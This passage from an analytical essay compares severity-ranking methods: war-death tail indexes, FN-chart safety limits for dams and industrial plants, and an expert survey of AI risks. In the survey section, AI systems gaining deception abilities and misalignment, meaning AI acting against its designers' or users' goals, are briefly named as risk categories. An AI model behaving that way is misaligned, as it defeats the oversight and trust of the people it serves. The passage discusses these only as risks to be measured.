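With a tail index of 0.6, the point-density framing still favours the smaller of two wars that differ in size by a factor of 1,000, but by 63 to 1 instead of 63,000 to 1. Equal-ratio bands now favour the larger war by about 16 to 1 (1,000 to the power 0.4). For the bands Pinsent first named, whose starting points differ by a factor of 10,000, the corrected ratio is about 40 to 1 in favour of the larger band, whereas he and Grilo had settled on 251 to 1 in favour of the smaller.

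With an index of 1.6, both framings put small wars first and differed only in how far ahead they put them. With the correct index, they give different orders, so a donor who picks the wrong framing funds prevention of the wrong wars. Grilo's fallback position, that smaller wars account for more expected deaths, therefore fails for the data he cited. The correction also supports the Founders Pledge preference for large wars over small ones, although the multiplier for wars 10,000 times apart in size is about 40, not 10,000.

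None of this depends on the exact index. Across the range that Grilo quoted, the true tail index runs from 0.35 to 0.74, so the larger of two bands 1,000 times apart has between 6 and 89 times the expected deaths. Newman's review has a higher density exponent for wars, 1.8, because it uses a different list and measures deaths relative to population, but the larger band still has about 4 times the expected deaths. The smaller band would have more expected deaths only if Clauset's exponent were above 2, nearly seven standard errors from his estimate.

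Pinsent's unanswered objection about the twentieth century was a good one. With an index of 0.6 and a limit of 8 billion deaths, wars that kill at least 100,000 people account for about 99% of the deaths from wars that kill at least 100, not 1.6%.

### How much depends on wars nobody has seen

When the tail index is below 1, expected deaths depend on the curve's upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb point out that without a limit, human extinction would eventually be certain and averages from past wars would be meaningless. They therefore set the limit at the world's population.

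The next table gives the share of expected deaths that comes from wars with more than 1 million deaths, if the power law starts at Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths and stops abruptly at the limit.

| Largest possible war | Tail index 0.53 | Tail index 1.53 (the misreading) |
|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million deaths (the Second World War) | 75% | 6% |
| 100 million deaths | 90% | 7% |
| 8 billion deaths | 99% | 7% |

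With the limit at 8 billion deaths per war, about 95% of the expected deaths come from wars deadlier than any in Clauset's data, so the size of the total is mostly extrapolation. The average war above the threshold would kill about 5.6 million people under that limit, but about 300,000 if no war could be deadlier than the Second World War. The order of the bands doesn't depend on the extrapolation, because even under the lower limit, wars that kill more than 1 million people would account for three quarters of the expected deaths.

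Cirillo and Taleb handle the limit more carefully. They transform the death tolls with a logarithm that leaves ordinary wars almost unchanged but stretches the scale near the world's population, 7.2 billion at the time, out to infinity. They then fit a curve to the stretched data and convert the result back to get what they call the shadow mean. This is the average to expect after allowing for disasters that haven't happened yet. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the shadow mean is about 37 million deaths, while the plain average of past conflicts is about 18 million.

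That doubling depends on the assumed limit on deaths. Cirillo and Taleb show that raising the limit to 9 billion makes little difference, but they only tested limits of the same order of magnitude. In their data, no conflict has killed more than 19% of the world's population. If no war could exceed about that share, the shadow mean would drop to roughly 20 million, not much above the plain average. Their method correctly accounts for a limit but can't be used to determine what it is.

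Clauset concedes that the 95 wars include few large ones. No single war dominates the standard estimate of the exponent, though, because it uses all 51 wars above the threshold. Leaving out the Second World War would raise the tail index only from 0.53 to about 0.57. The shortage is a bigger problem for judging whether the risk has changed. Wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. In Clauset's simulations with a constant risk, a lull at least this quiet appeared 62% of the time. He found that the calm would have to last about another century before it became good evidence that the risk had fallen. There may be other grounds for believing that nuclear deterrence or trade has made large wars less likely, but the death tolls don't yet support that belief.

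Whether wars have a natural stopping point depends partly on how they grow. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied yearly battle deaths within conflicts from 1946 to 2008 and found that a tenfold or even hundredfold rise from one year to the next was about as likely as an equally large fall. Their model could reproduce the sizes of past wars only if it included such jumps, so duration alone doesn't explain the largest wars. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large. Wars between states showed no such tendency, although the data included only 18 that lasted more than a year. This is some of the evidence missing from the dispute over Founders Pledge. It suggests that small wars can grow very quickly, and that a funder has more reason to worry about extreme severity in wars between states than in civil wars.

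### Counting wars, battles or attacks

The same killings can have a tail index above or below 1 depending on what counts as one event. Spagat and colleagues report that the density exponent for individual clashes within a war clusters around 2.5, which means a tail index of 1.5. At that index, lower severity bands account for more deaths than higher ones. When each whole war counts as one event, the index is below 1 and the higher bands account for more deaths.

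To see whether both could be true, they simulated 1,000 wars. Each war consisted of a random number of clashes, with sizes drawn from a power law whose density exponent was close to 2.5. When they added up the clash sizes in each war and fitted a curve to the totals, the exponent was about 1.5 to 1.7, as in the historical record. A few simulated wars had both many clashes and an unusually high proportion of large ones, and these made the tail heavier.

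So a peacekeeping force that can prevent individual clashes and a diplomat who can prevent whole wars could reasonably rank severity in opposite ways for the same deaths. Terrorism resembles the clashes. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti cite a density exponent of 2.4 to 2.5 for terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2005. That gives a tail index of 1.4 to 1.5, so each tenfold band of attacks has about 2.5 to 3 times the deaths of the next band up.

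How historians group conflicts also affects the count. Cirillo and Taleb note that labels such as the Mongol invasions or the Hundred Years' War join many separate conflicts into one enormous event. They considered cutting every conflict into pieces of at most 25 years, but questioned why the limit should be 25 rather than 17. Instead, they treated each death toll as uncertain and redid the fit many times, using random values between the lowest and highest estimates and leaving out some conflicts. The tail index barely changed. This suggests that errors in the death tolls have little effect on the index, but it doesn't test what would happen if historians had divided up the wars differently.

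Some of the exponents for "conflicts" may describe single years of fighting rather than whole conflicts. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti count 1,957 events in a database from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Clauset and colleagues extracted about 320 conflicts, with 1,833 yearly entries, from a later version of the same database. The 1,957 events are therefore probably yearly entries too.

A funder could also sort wars by type instead of size. The averages that Clauset and colleagues give for the period since 1946 imply about 3.5 million battle deaths in 38 wars between states and about 4 million in 191 civil wars. These similar totals give some reason to doubt Pinsent's view that wars between states deserve more attention than civil wars. But the period contains no war on the scale of either world war, and a single war of that size would have made the total for wars between states far higher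 than the total for civil wars.

### Where the curve bends

Grilo later examined conflict deaths over a longer period, in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024). He used a catalogue that covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilians, and he measured each year's conflict deaths as a share of the world's population. He also ran a similar analysis of epidemics and pandemics from 1500 to 2023. Both analyses sort the years into tenfold bands:

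| Share of the world's population killed in the year | Conflicts: share of the total | Epidemics: share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 23.0% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| 1% to 10% | none | 33.9% |
| above 10% | none | 16.5% |

For conflicts, the total rises with each band up to the one from 0.1% to 1%, which would mean 8 to 80 million deaths in a year at today's population. Grilo had concluded the opposite from the misread exponent. No year exceeded that band, and the worst reached 0.99%. Grilo found that beyond about 0.1%, the frequency of bad years falls much faster than a power law predicts, and he argued that forecasts of the very worst wars should rely mostly on this steep part of the curve.

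If Grilo is right, expected deaths from war rise with each severity band up to some point and then collapse, so the bands that would matter most on an unbroken power law account for almost none of them. There are reasons to be cautious about this. Grilo suggests that the curve bends because deaths can't exceed the world's population, but that limit is 1,000 times higher than the point where the bend occurs, so it can't be the explanation. Counting by year also splits a long war into several moderate entries.

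His correction for missing records also affects which period looks deadliest. He assumed that the catalogue captured 4% of conflict deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700 and 90% in 1900, based on figures that the catalogue's compiler described as little better than a wild guess. This multiplies the recorded deaths of the Thirty Years' War by 11 or 12 and makes the early 17th century the deadliest period in the data. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the world wars. The correction makes sense for small, forgotten conflicts, but it seems far too large for one of the best-known wars in European history.

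The epidemic totals don't end as abruptly as the conflict totals. Both peak in the same band, but half of the epidemic total lies above it, and Grilo concluded that past data don't rule out far worse pandemics. This result also has weaknesses, because the deadliest years, 1519 and 1520, belong to the spread of Old World diseases in the Americas, which can't happen again in the same form, and because the correction for missing records multiplies the reported deaths for 1520 about sixteenfold.

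*Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers catastrophes in general. It estimates that those killing about 0.1% of the population occur 0.08 times a year, those killing about 1% occur 0.02 times a year, and those killing about 10% occur 0.002 times a year. Multiplying size by frequency gives an expected annual loss of 0.008% of the population for the smallest band and 0.02% for each of the other two. Ranking by expected loss therefore puts the 1% and 10% bands level, and both above the 0.1% band.

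### Small disasters and entry thresholds

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction uses two severity bands for disasters. Intensive risk comes from rare, severe disasters that hit many people or buildings at once, such as a major earthquake near a city. Extensive risk comes from frequent and mostly local floods, landslides and storms that each do limited harm. In its assessments, the office has found that intensive disasters cause most of the deaths, while extensive ones account for a much larger share of the damage to homes, roads and schools than of the deaths. A government that ranks the two by deaths will therefore give small floods lower priority than one that ranks them by damaged homes.

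Many small events never reach the international databases. EM-DAT, the source of Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's disaster figures, generally lists an event only if it killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a declared emergency or a call for international help. The 16,295 disasters they took from it killed an average of about 2,360 people each, but that average depends as much on which events the database includes as on how deadly disasters are.

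The share of harm that a threshold leaves out depends on the tail index. Suppose a database drops every event with fewer than 10 deaths, and that deaths per event follow a power law from one to a million. With a tail index of 0.5, the database would miss 68% of events but only 0.2% of deaths. With an index of 1.5, it would miss 97% of events and 68% of deaths.

The published fits for disasters suggest the first case. But the fit for all disasters uses only those with more than 5,000 deaths, so it can't be used to estimate how many landslides kill three people. A tail index for deaths also doesn't apply to damage. If small floods destroy many homes but kill almost nobody, a threshold based on deaths could remove most of the damage from the record while leaving the death toll nearly complete.

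## Safety limits for dams and industrial plants

Regulators of dams and chemical plants have to decide how often an accident of each size is allowed to happen. Several have published these limits as a line on a chart, and its slope determines how much rarer a large accident has to be than a small one.

### Reading the chart

An FN-chart plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N on logarithmic axes. An analyst calculates F for a plant at every N and draws the results as a curve, which should stay below the regulator's limit line along its whole length. The chart uses the cumulative framing but avoids its usual bias towards low thresholds, because the regulator compares the plant's frequency at each N with the limit at the same N.

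TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, from the same engineering textbook as *Risk Curve*, gives the general formula for a limit line as F ≤ C/N^α. The constant C sets the line's height. The line's slope on the chart is −α, so α corresponds to the tail index of a severity curve.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has published a single point. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, extends the point to a line by assuming a slope of −1. C is then 50 divided by 5,000, or 0.01.

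The Dutch line is steeper, with a slope of −2 and C equal to 0.001. It allows accidents that kill 10 or more people once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill 100 or more once in 10 million years, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid ter verduidelijking en als handvat bij artikel 7.18* (2024), a guide for planners in the province of South Holland.

The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) cover 360 dams and dikes in the western states. Their limit is 1 in 10,000 per year for up to 10 deaths. It then falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, reaching 1 in a million per year at 1,000 deaths, and stays there for higher death tolls.

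| Deaths | HSE's point, extended with slope −1 | Bureau of Reclamation | Dutch line for industrial sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

If a chemical plant has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of killing 100 or more people, its risk is one-fifth of the British line and 200 times the Dutch one. Dutch officials could still approve the plant, because their line is a reference value they must consider, not a legal maximum.

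Reclamation's figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, a paper on dam safety, points out that most authorities use the cumulative FN-chart while Reclamation plots the probability of failure itself against deaths, and that this can affect whether a dam passes. Suppose a dam has a 9 in 100,000 yearly chance of a failure that kills 10 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 100. On a cumulative chart with the limit 0.001/N, the dam is exactly at the limit for both 10 and 100 deaths, so it passes. Reclamation adds up the expected deaths, and between 10 and 1,000 deaths its limit is 0.001 expected deaths a year. This dam's total is 0.0019, which is above the guideline.

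### What the slope means

A line of slope −1 has the same shape as a severity curve with a tail index of 1, so it allows the same expected deaths in every equal-ratio band. For a tenfold band, it allows C times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 times C. The British line therefore allows 0.023 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill 10 to 100 people, and another 0.023 from accidents that kill 100 to 1,000.

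On a line of slope −2, the expected deaths allowed per year in a tenfold band equal 1.8 times C divided by the band's lower edge. The Dutch line therefore allows 0.00018 expected deaths a year between 10 and 100 deaths and 0.000018 between 100 and 1,000. Each band's allowance is a tenth of that of the band below it. TU Delft calls slope −1 risk neutral and slope −2 risk averse. Under the Dutch line, an accident with 100 deaths in effect counts as 100 times as bad as one with 10, although it kills only ten times as many people.

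One rationale for the exponent of 2 comes from a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, which proposed capping the sum of the country's expected yearly deaths from an activity and three standard deviations. If a plant can have only one kind of accident, with N deaths and a small yearly probability p, the standard deviation of its yearly deaths is about N times the square root of p. Under a cap on the standard deviation, the highest allowed p is therefore proportional to 1/N². TU Delft notes that a national cap of 3, shared among 1,000 independent plants, gives each plant a limit of 0.001/N², which is the official limit.

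The example in TU Delft's textbook understates this effect. It compares a 1 in 100 chance of one death with a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, and the textbook gives them almost the same standard deviation, 0.0995 and 0.1000. But its formula multiplies the variance by N, the number of deaths, when it should multiply by N squared, so the correct standard deviation for the larger accident is about 1.0. Under the committee's rule, the larger accident scores about 3.0 and the smaller one 0.3.

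Reclamation's limit, by contrast, allows more expected deaths for the largest disasters. The maximum allowed chance of failure stays at one in a million a year for dams that could kill more than 1,000 people, so a dam that could kill 10,000 may have 0.01 expected deaths a year, ten times the allowance for a dam that could kill 1,000. Reclamation keeps the limit flat because further safety work achieves little past a certain point, and under a stricter limit, dams with less than a one-in-a-million chance of failure would compete for funds with dams that are much more likely to fail. To compensate, it expects its engineers to look harder for practicable improvements where more people could die.

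### Which severity curves cross the line

If a plant's risk follows a power law, its frequency curve crosses the limit line when the tail index is lower than the line's steepness and the curve extends to high enough death counts. Curves with a tail index below 1 can therefore cross a line of slope −1, and those with an index below 2 can cross a line of slope −2. A plant with a higher index can exceed the limit only at low death counts. The table shows where the curve crosses the limit for a plant whose frequency at 10 deaths is a tenth of the limit.

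| Tail index of the plant's curve | Crosses a line of slope −1 at | Crosses a line of slope −2 at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 deaths | about 46 deaths |
| 1 | never (parallel) | 100 deaths |
| 1.5 | never | 1,000 deaths |
| 2 | never | never (parallel) |

Severity curves with tail indexes near 0.5, like those for whole wars or all disasters, would eventually cross both lines. A curve with an index of 1.4 to 1.5, like the one for terrorist attacks, would cross only the steeper line.

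A real plant's curve ends at the number of people an explosion or toxic cloud could reach. With a tail index of 0.5, the plant in the table passes the slope −1 test if fewer than 1,000 people could die. Planners can therefore keep a plant below the line by limiting how many people live nearby, without changing the plant itself. The South Holland guide suggests putting detached houses near the hazard and denser housing further away.

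### Two plants that pass apart and fail together

The most serious criticism of limit lines came from Evans and Verlander (1997), who argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such lines can produce unreasonable or inconsistent conclusions.

The conclusions can be unreasonable because a plant passes or fails based only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. Two hypothetical plants judged against the British line show the problem. The first has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. That chance is 10% over the limit, so the plant fails, with 0.011 expected deaths a year. The second plant's curve is exactly on the line at every size from 1 to 1,000 deaths. It passes, although its expected deaths are about 0.075 a year, nearly seven times as many.

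For the inconsistency, Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, use two plants and a limit of 1/N. They score each plant by the largest ratio of its curve to the line, so a score of 1 is just tolerable. (Dutch planners use the same ratio and call it the exceedance factor.)

| | Accidents per year | Deaths per accident | Expected deaths per year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
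| Plant 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Plant 2 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, against a doubled limit of 2/N | 0.11 | 10 or 100 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Both, against the single limit of 1/N | 0.11 | 10 or 100 | 2 | 1.1 |

If both plants are just tolerable, the pair should be just tolerable against the sum of their limits, but it scores 0.55 instead of 1. Each plant reaches its limit at an accident size where the other is below its own, and pooling them hides this. If both plants have accidents 50% more often, each scores 1.5 and fails, but the pair scores 0.825 and passes. The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, which Evans and Høj don't calculate. An inspector who counted the two plants as one site and kept the limit for a single site would fail a pair that passed separately.

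The total risk these limits allow depends heavily on what counts as one plant. HSE counts all the chemical units that one company controls at one location. The Dutch line for transport routes applies to each kilometre and allows an accident that kills 10 or more people once in 10,000 years. A 100-kilometre pipeline could therefore have such an accident once a century without exceeding the limit on any kilometre.

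Evans and Verlander instead propose minimising expected disutility, which amounts to expected harm. This measure is consistent because the total for two plants is always the sum of their separate totals. It can also account for aversion to large accidents. A regulator who wanted the Dutch weighting could count each accident as the square of its deaths and still add the totals across plants.

In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to rely on expected deaths, because recent research had questioned giving explicit extra weight to larger accidents. It set the boundary of the worst region at a "potential loss of life" of 75,000, without giving a unit. If the unit is deaths per million years, this matches the 0.075 deaths a year expected at a plant whose risk lies exactly on the British line for accidents of up to 1,000 deaths.

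### Why regulators keep the lines

HSE admits that the method has drawbacks, but considers it a helpful tool "in the absence of much else" and values being able to compare industrial accidents with natural disasters on one chart. Its 50-death criterion is based on a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks there, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. That is a reasonable basis for judging similar sites, but HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

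Reclamation wants transparent decisions and a consistent level of protection across its dams. It defends the height of its line by comparing it with everyday risk. About 0.9% of Americans died in 2019, which is 90 times the limit of 1 in 10,000, so living below a dam that meets the guideline adds little to a typical person's risk. It says the slope's exact value matters less than holding dams that could cause mass casualties to a higher standard. Engineers also have to write a case that covers the dam's design and condition as well as the numbers, and that case can justify leaving a dam above the line or repairing one below it.

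This partly answers Evans and Verlander. An inconsistent rule does less damage when it only starts a discussion, but engineers still need another way to settle that discussion, and adding up expected harm is an obvious candidate.

Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note for Dutch local governments, reports that an evaluation found the FN-curve a poor match for how officials and citizens experience risk. The national government therefore introduced "attention areas", zones around a hazard where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. This shifts attention from the frequency of accidents to their consequences. South Holland still asks for the FN calculation where a development might raise the risk above the FN criterion line.

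### Do people want large accidents to count for more?

TU Delft attributes the steeper line to public aversion to large numbers of deaths. If that is the justification, people should prefer preventing one accident with 100 deaths to preventing 100 accidents with one death each.

Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, observed that many government agencies gave large accidents extra weight, although there had been no evidence that lay people wanted this. As the title indicates, his experiments produced evidence that they did not. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no formula based on the death toll alone could capture an accident's impact on society. For example, a small accident at a nuclear plant may alarm people more than a train crash that kills many, because they take it as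 a warning of worse to come.

Standard economic methods don't give extra weight to deaths that happen together either. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for policies that make multiple deaths less likely while leaving expected deaths unchanged. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis and three common ways of adding up individual welfare all lack this property. In their model, the results of these methods depend only on each person's wealth and chance of dying. If 100 people each face a 1% risk, the result is the same whether they would die separately or all at once. A government that wants to treat the cases differently has to use a method that includes the preference, such as the welfare functions the paper describes.

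People seem to dread disasters more than scattered deaths, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. But dreading a disaster is different from wanting a regulator to accept more deaths overall to avoid one, and a slope of −2 can lead to that trade. The better argument for that slope is probably the South Holland guide's, that the ultimate aim is to prevent social disruption. A town that loses 1,000 people in a day may lose its hospital staff and local government. But this argument needs evidence about disruption, which opinion surveys can't supply.

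### Setting such limits for AI

Most AI developers don't yet state limits that anyone could draw on an FN-chart. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they mostly use capability thresholds, which require the developer to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. These thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and don't specify a number of deaths or a frequency. The paper points to recent work on quantitative risk tiers, including work by Wisakanto and colleagues, as a way to make the thresholds more robust.

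*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they state a numerical risk tolerance. One developer scored 0% because its framework referred only to capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks". For full marks, a developer has to express its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. For a single scenario, a cap on that product is a line of slope −1 on a log-log plot of probability against severity. The grading scheme therefore gives large accidents no extra weight, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths would count the same as a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths.

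The choice of slope matters far more for AI than for a chemical plant because the possible death tolls are much larger. None of the regulators designed their limits for a million deaths, but if extended that far, Reclamation's flat stretch would allow such an event once in a million years, the British line once in 100 million, and the Dutch line once in a quadrillion (a million billion). The three limits span a factor of 100 at 10 deaths and a factor of a billion at a million deaths. For comparison, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, though their definition of catastrophe also includes large financial losses.

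Even when the limit line is agreed, someone has to estimate the system's FN-curve to compare with it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that modeling every possible scenario is extremely difficult and recommends starting with a few. It also calls for thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Starting with a few scenarios is sensible, but an FN-curve adds up all the ways an accident can happen, so leaving some out makes a system look safer than it is. An AI system that exceeds the limit with only three scenarios counted has clearly failed, but one that stays below it might exceed it if others were included.

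Dam engineers' methods show what the estimates would require. The US Bureau of Reclamation breaks each possible failure into a chain of events, estimates the probability of each event given the ones before it, and multiplies these probabilities together. Most of these probabilities come from expert judgement. To estimate deaths, it usually relies on fatality rates derived from about 60 cases over 100 years. McCann and Lundqvist (2022) note in *F-N Curves for Public Safety Risks Associated with Dam Failures* that historical data also served as a benchmark for current tolerable-risk guidelines.

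The chain for an AI-assisted attack might run from an attempt to misuse the model, to a failure of its safeguards, to a working weapon, to deaths. Developers can measure the early steps by counting attempts and testing how often safeguards fail. The last steps are harder to estimate because there are far fewer than 60 past cases of mass death to learn from. An estimate could still help compare two safeguards that act early in the chain, because the unknown later steps cancel out.

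A regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to a model, a developer or the whole industry. If ten developers each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a disaster, the public would face a yearly chance of about 1 in 100,000. Many developers assess marginal risk, which is the extra risk compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving. If each new model were 10% riskier than the last, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6, though no single increase would look alarming. A fixed limit would catch this if assessors measured the total risk each time.

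Finally, a chart of deaths leaves out other harm. In 2017, damage to a spillway at Oroville Dam in California forced more than 180,000 people to evacuate and cost over $1 billion to repair, but the dam didn't breach. Reclamation has since begun to assess such incidents separately, on a grid of probability against economic cost that has no limit line. Fraud and the theft of personal data can also do enormous damage without killing anyone, so AI regulators would need a similar way to assess them.

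## An expert survey of 24 AI risks in five bands

A severity scale that covers fraud and lost privacy as well as deaths has to put very different harms in the same band. Saeri and colleagues needed such a scale to survey 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

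MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that led the survey, asked experts how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm over the next five years. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the levels, once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds safeguards aimed at AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of answers ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

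| Band | Deaths | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | none, at most minor injuries | under $10,000 | at most a contained leak of basic data |
| 2 Minor | none, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | breach affecting more than 1 million people |
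| 5 Catastrophic | more than 1 million | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment, civil rights and democracy. When a risk could cause several kinds, experts were instructed to rate it by the one that reached the highest level. MIT's tracker of AI incidents uses a related scale.

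### Several rankings from the same answers

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues say that level would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, such as the guidelines for dams. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

These figures use only the top band. The team identified the five most severe risks by mean rank instead, numbering the bands from 1 to 5 and averaging the numbers, weighted by probability. MIT FutureTech's interactive chart, *Severity × Likelihood*, plots the mean rank against a third summary, the probability of substantial harm or worse. Readers of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Delphi findings* can sort the risks by any band or by mean rank.

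| Risk | Mean rank | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems gain abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. The two risks have the same mean rank, although the experts thought dangerous capabilities about 30% more likely to lead to catastrophe.

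False information is fifth by mean rank but seventh at best by chance of catastrophe, at 12.8%. The survey's text implies higher chances for misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users (about 17%), and for governance failure (about 14%).

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mixes up the two rankings. It takes the five risks with the highest mean rank, including false information, and gives each one's chance of catastrophe. The mistake is easy to make because MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the same five as having the "most severe expected harms". A reader could reasonably take that to mean expected harm in the usual sense, which the mean rank doesn't measure.

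*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the same team's study of what 200 large companies say publicly about AI risks, uses yet another summary. It plots companies' acknowledgements against the median expert's probability of severe or catastrophic harm and finds no clear relationship. The text also reports that three of the five most severe risks, again those with the highest mean rank, were among the risks that companies acknowledged least. If misalignment replaced false information in the top five, the count would be four of five, since only 2% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged misalignment, compared with 16% for false information. The choice of summary makes the conclusion a little stronger or weaker here but doesn't overturn it.

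### Why risks with different tails tie

The mean rank equals 1 plus the sum of four exceedance probabilities: the chances of minor harm or worse, substantial harm or worse, severe harm or worse, and catastrophe. All four have equal weight, although the substantial band starts at one death and the catastrophic band at over a million.

Competitive dynamics has a chance of catastrophe 4.9 points lower than dangerous capabilities, so to tie it must score that much higher on the other three probabilities combined. False information has a chance of catastrophe 8.7 points lower than dangerous capabilities. It scores about 4 points higher on the other three combined, which offsets less than half of that gap, so it ends up slightly behind dangerous capabilities on mean rank. It still ranks above misalignment, which has a higher chance of catastrophe, because it scores higher on the other three.

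Neither summary gives a precise order. The mean ranks of the first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05, and the intervals for their chances of catastrophe overlap. Different people also rated different risks. The panel for dangerous capabilities had 120 experts and the panel for false information had 71, so some of the gap between these two risks' ratings may come from who answered.

In one question, Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to choose, from all 24 risks and without using bands, up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization, disinformation and influence, loss of consensus reality, and dangerous capabilities. Only three of these five are also in the top five by mean rank. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but 20th by severity. The team suggests that experts may have picked risks that were prominent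 outside their own field, or weighed concerns that the scale misses.

How much mitigation seems to help also depends on the summary used. The mean rank fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for every risk, and a fall of 0.53 from 3.49 is only about 15%. But the chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to about 7%, and from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous capabilities. Environmental harm, which isn't in the top five by mean rank, also had a 12% chance of catastrophe after mitigation. A regulator ranking risks by the chance of catastrophe that remains despite reasonable efforts would therefore put environmental harm well above competitive dynamics.

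Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts what any mitigation would cost or which specific measures would work. Each expert had to imagine what the pragmatic efforts were, so the differences between the two scenarios are a weak guide to where money would do the most good.

### A worked example

MIT FutureTech explains the mean rank with an invented risk that has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. Multiplying each band's probability by its number, from 1 to 5, gives 0.20, 0.60, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.25, which add up to a mean rank of 2.55. The catastrophic band contributes about a tenth of the total. The negligible band contributes nearly as much, but only because the numbering starts at 1 instead of 0.

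To turn the same probabilities into expected deaths, an analyst has to choose a typical death toll for each band. The bands are wide, so a sensible choice is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is about 10 deaths for the substantial band, 10,000 for the severe band and 89 million for the catastrophic band (if nothing can kill more than 8 billion people). This gives:

- Substantial: 0.30 × 10 = 3 expected deaths
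- Severe: 0.15 × 10,000 = 1,500 expected deaths
- Catastrophic: 0.05 × 89 million = about 4.5 million expected deaths

The catastrophic band now supplies more than 99.9% of the total. It would still supply 97% if every catastrophe killed only a million people, the band's minimum. The severe band would dominate only if severe outcomes typically killed hundreds of thousands of people and catastrophic ones barely more than a million.

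Two further invented risks show how far the rankings can diverge.

| Chance of each band, from negligible to catastrophic | Mean rank | Substantial or worse | Catastrophic | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 30, 15, 5% (MIT FutureTech's example) | 2.55 | 50% | 5% | 4.5 million |
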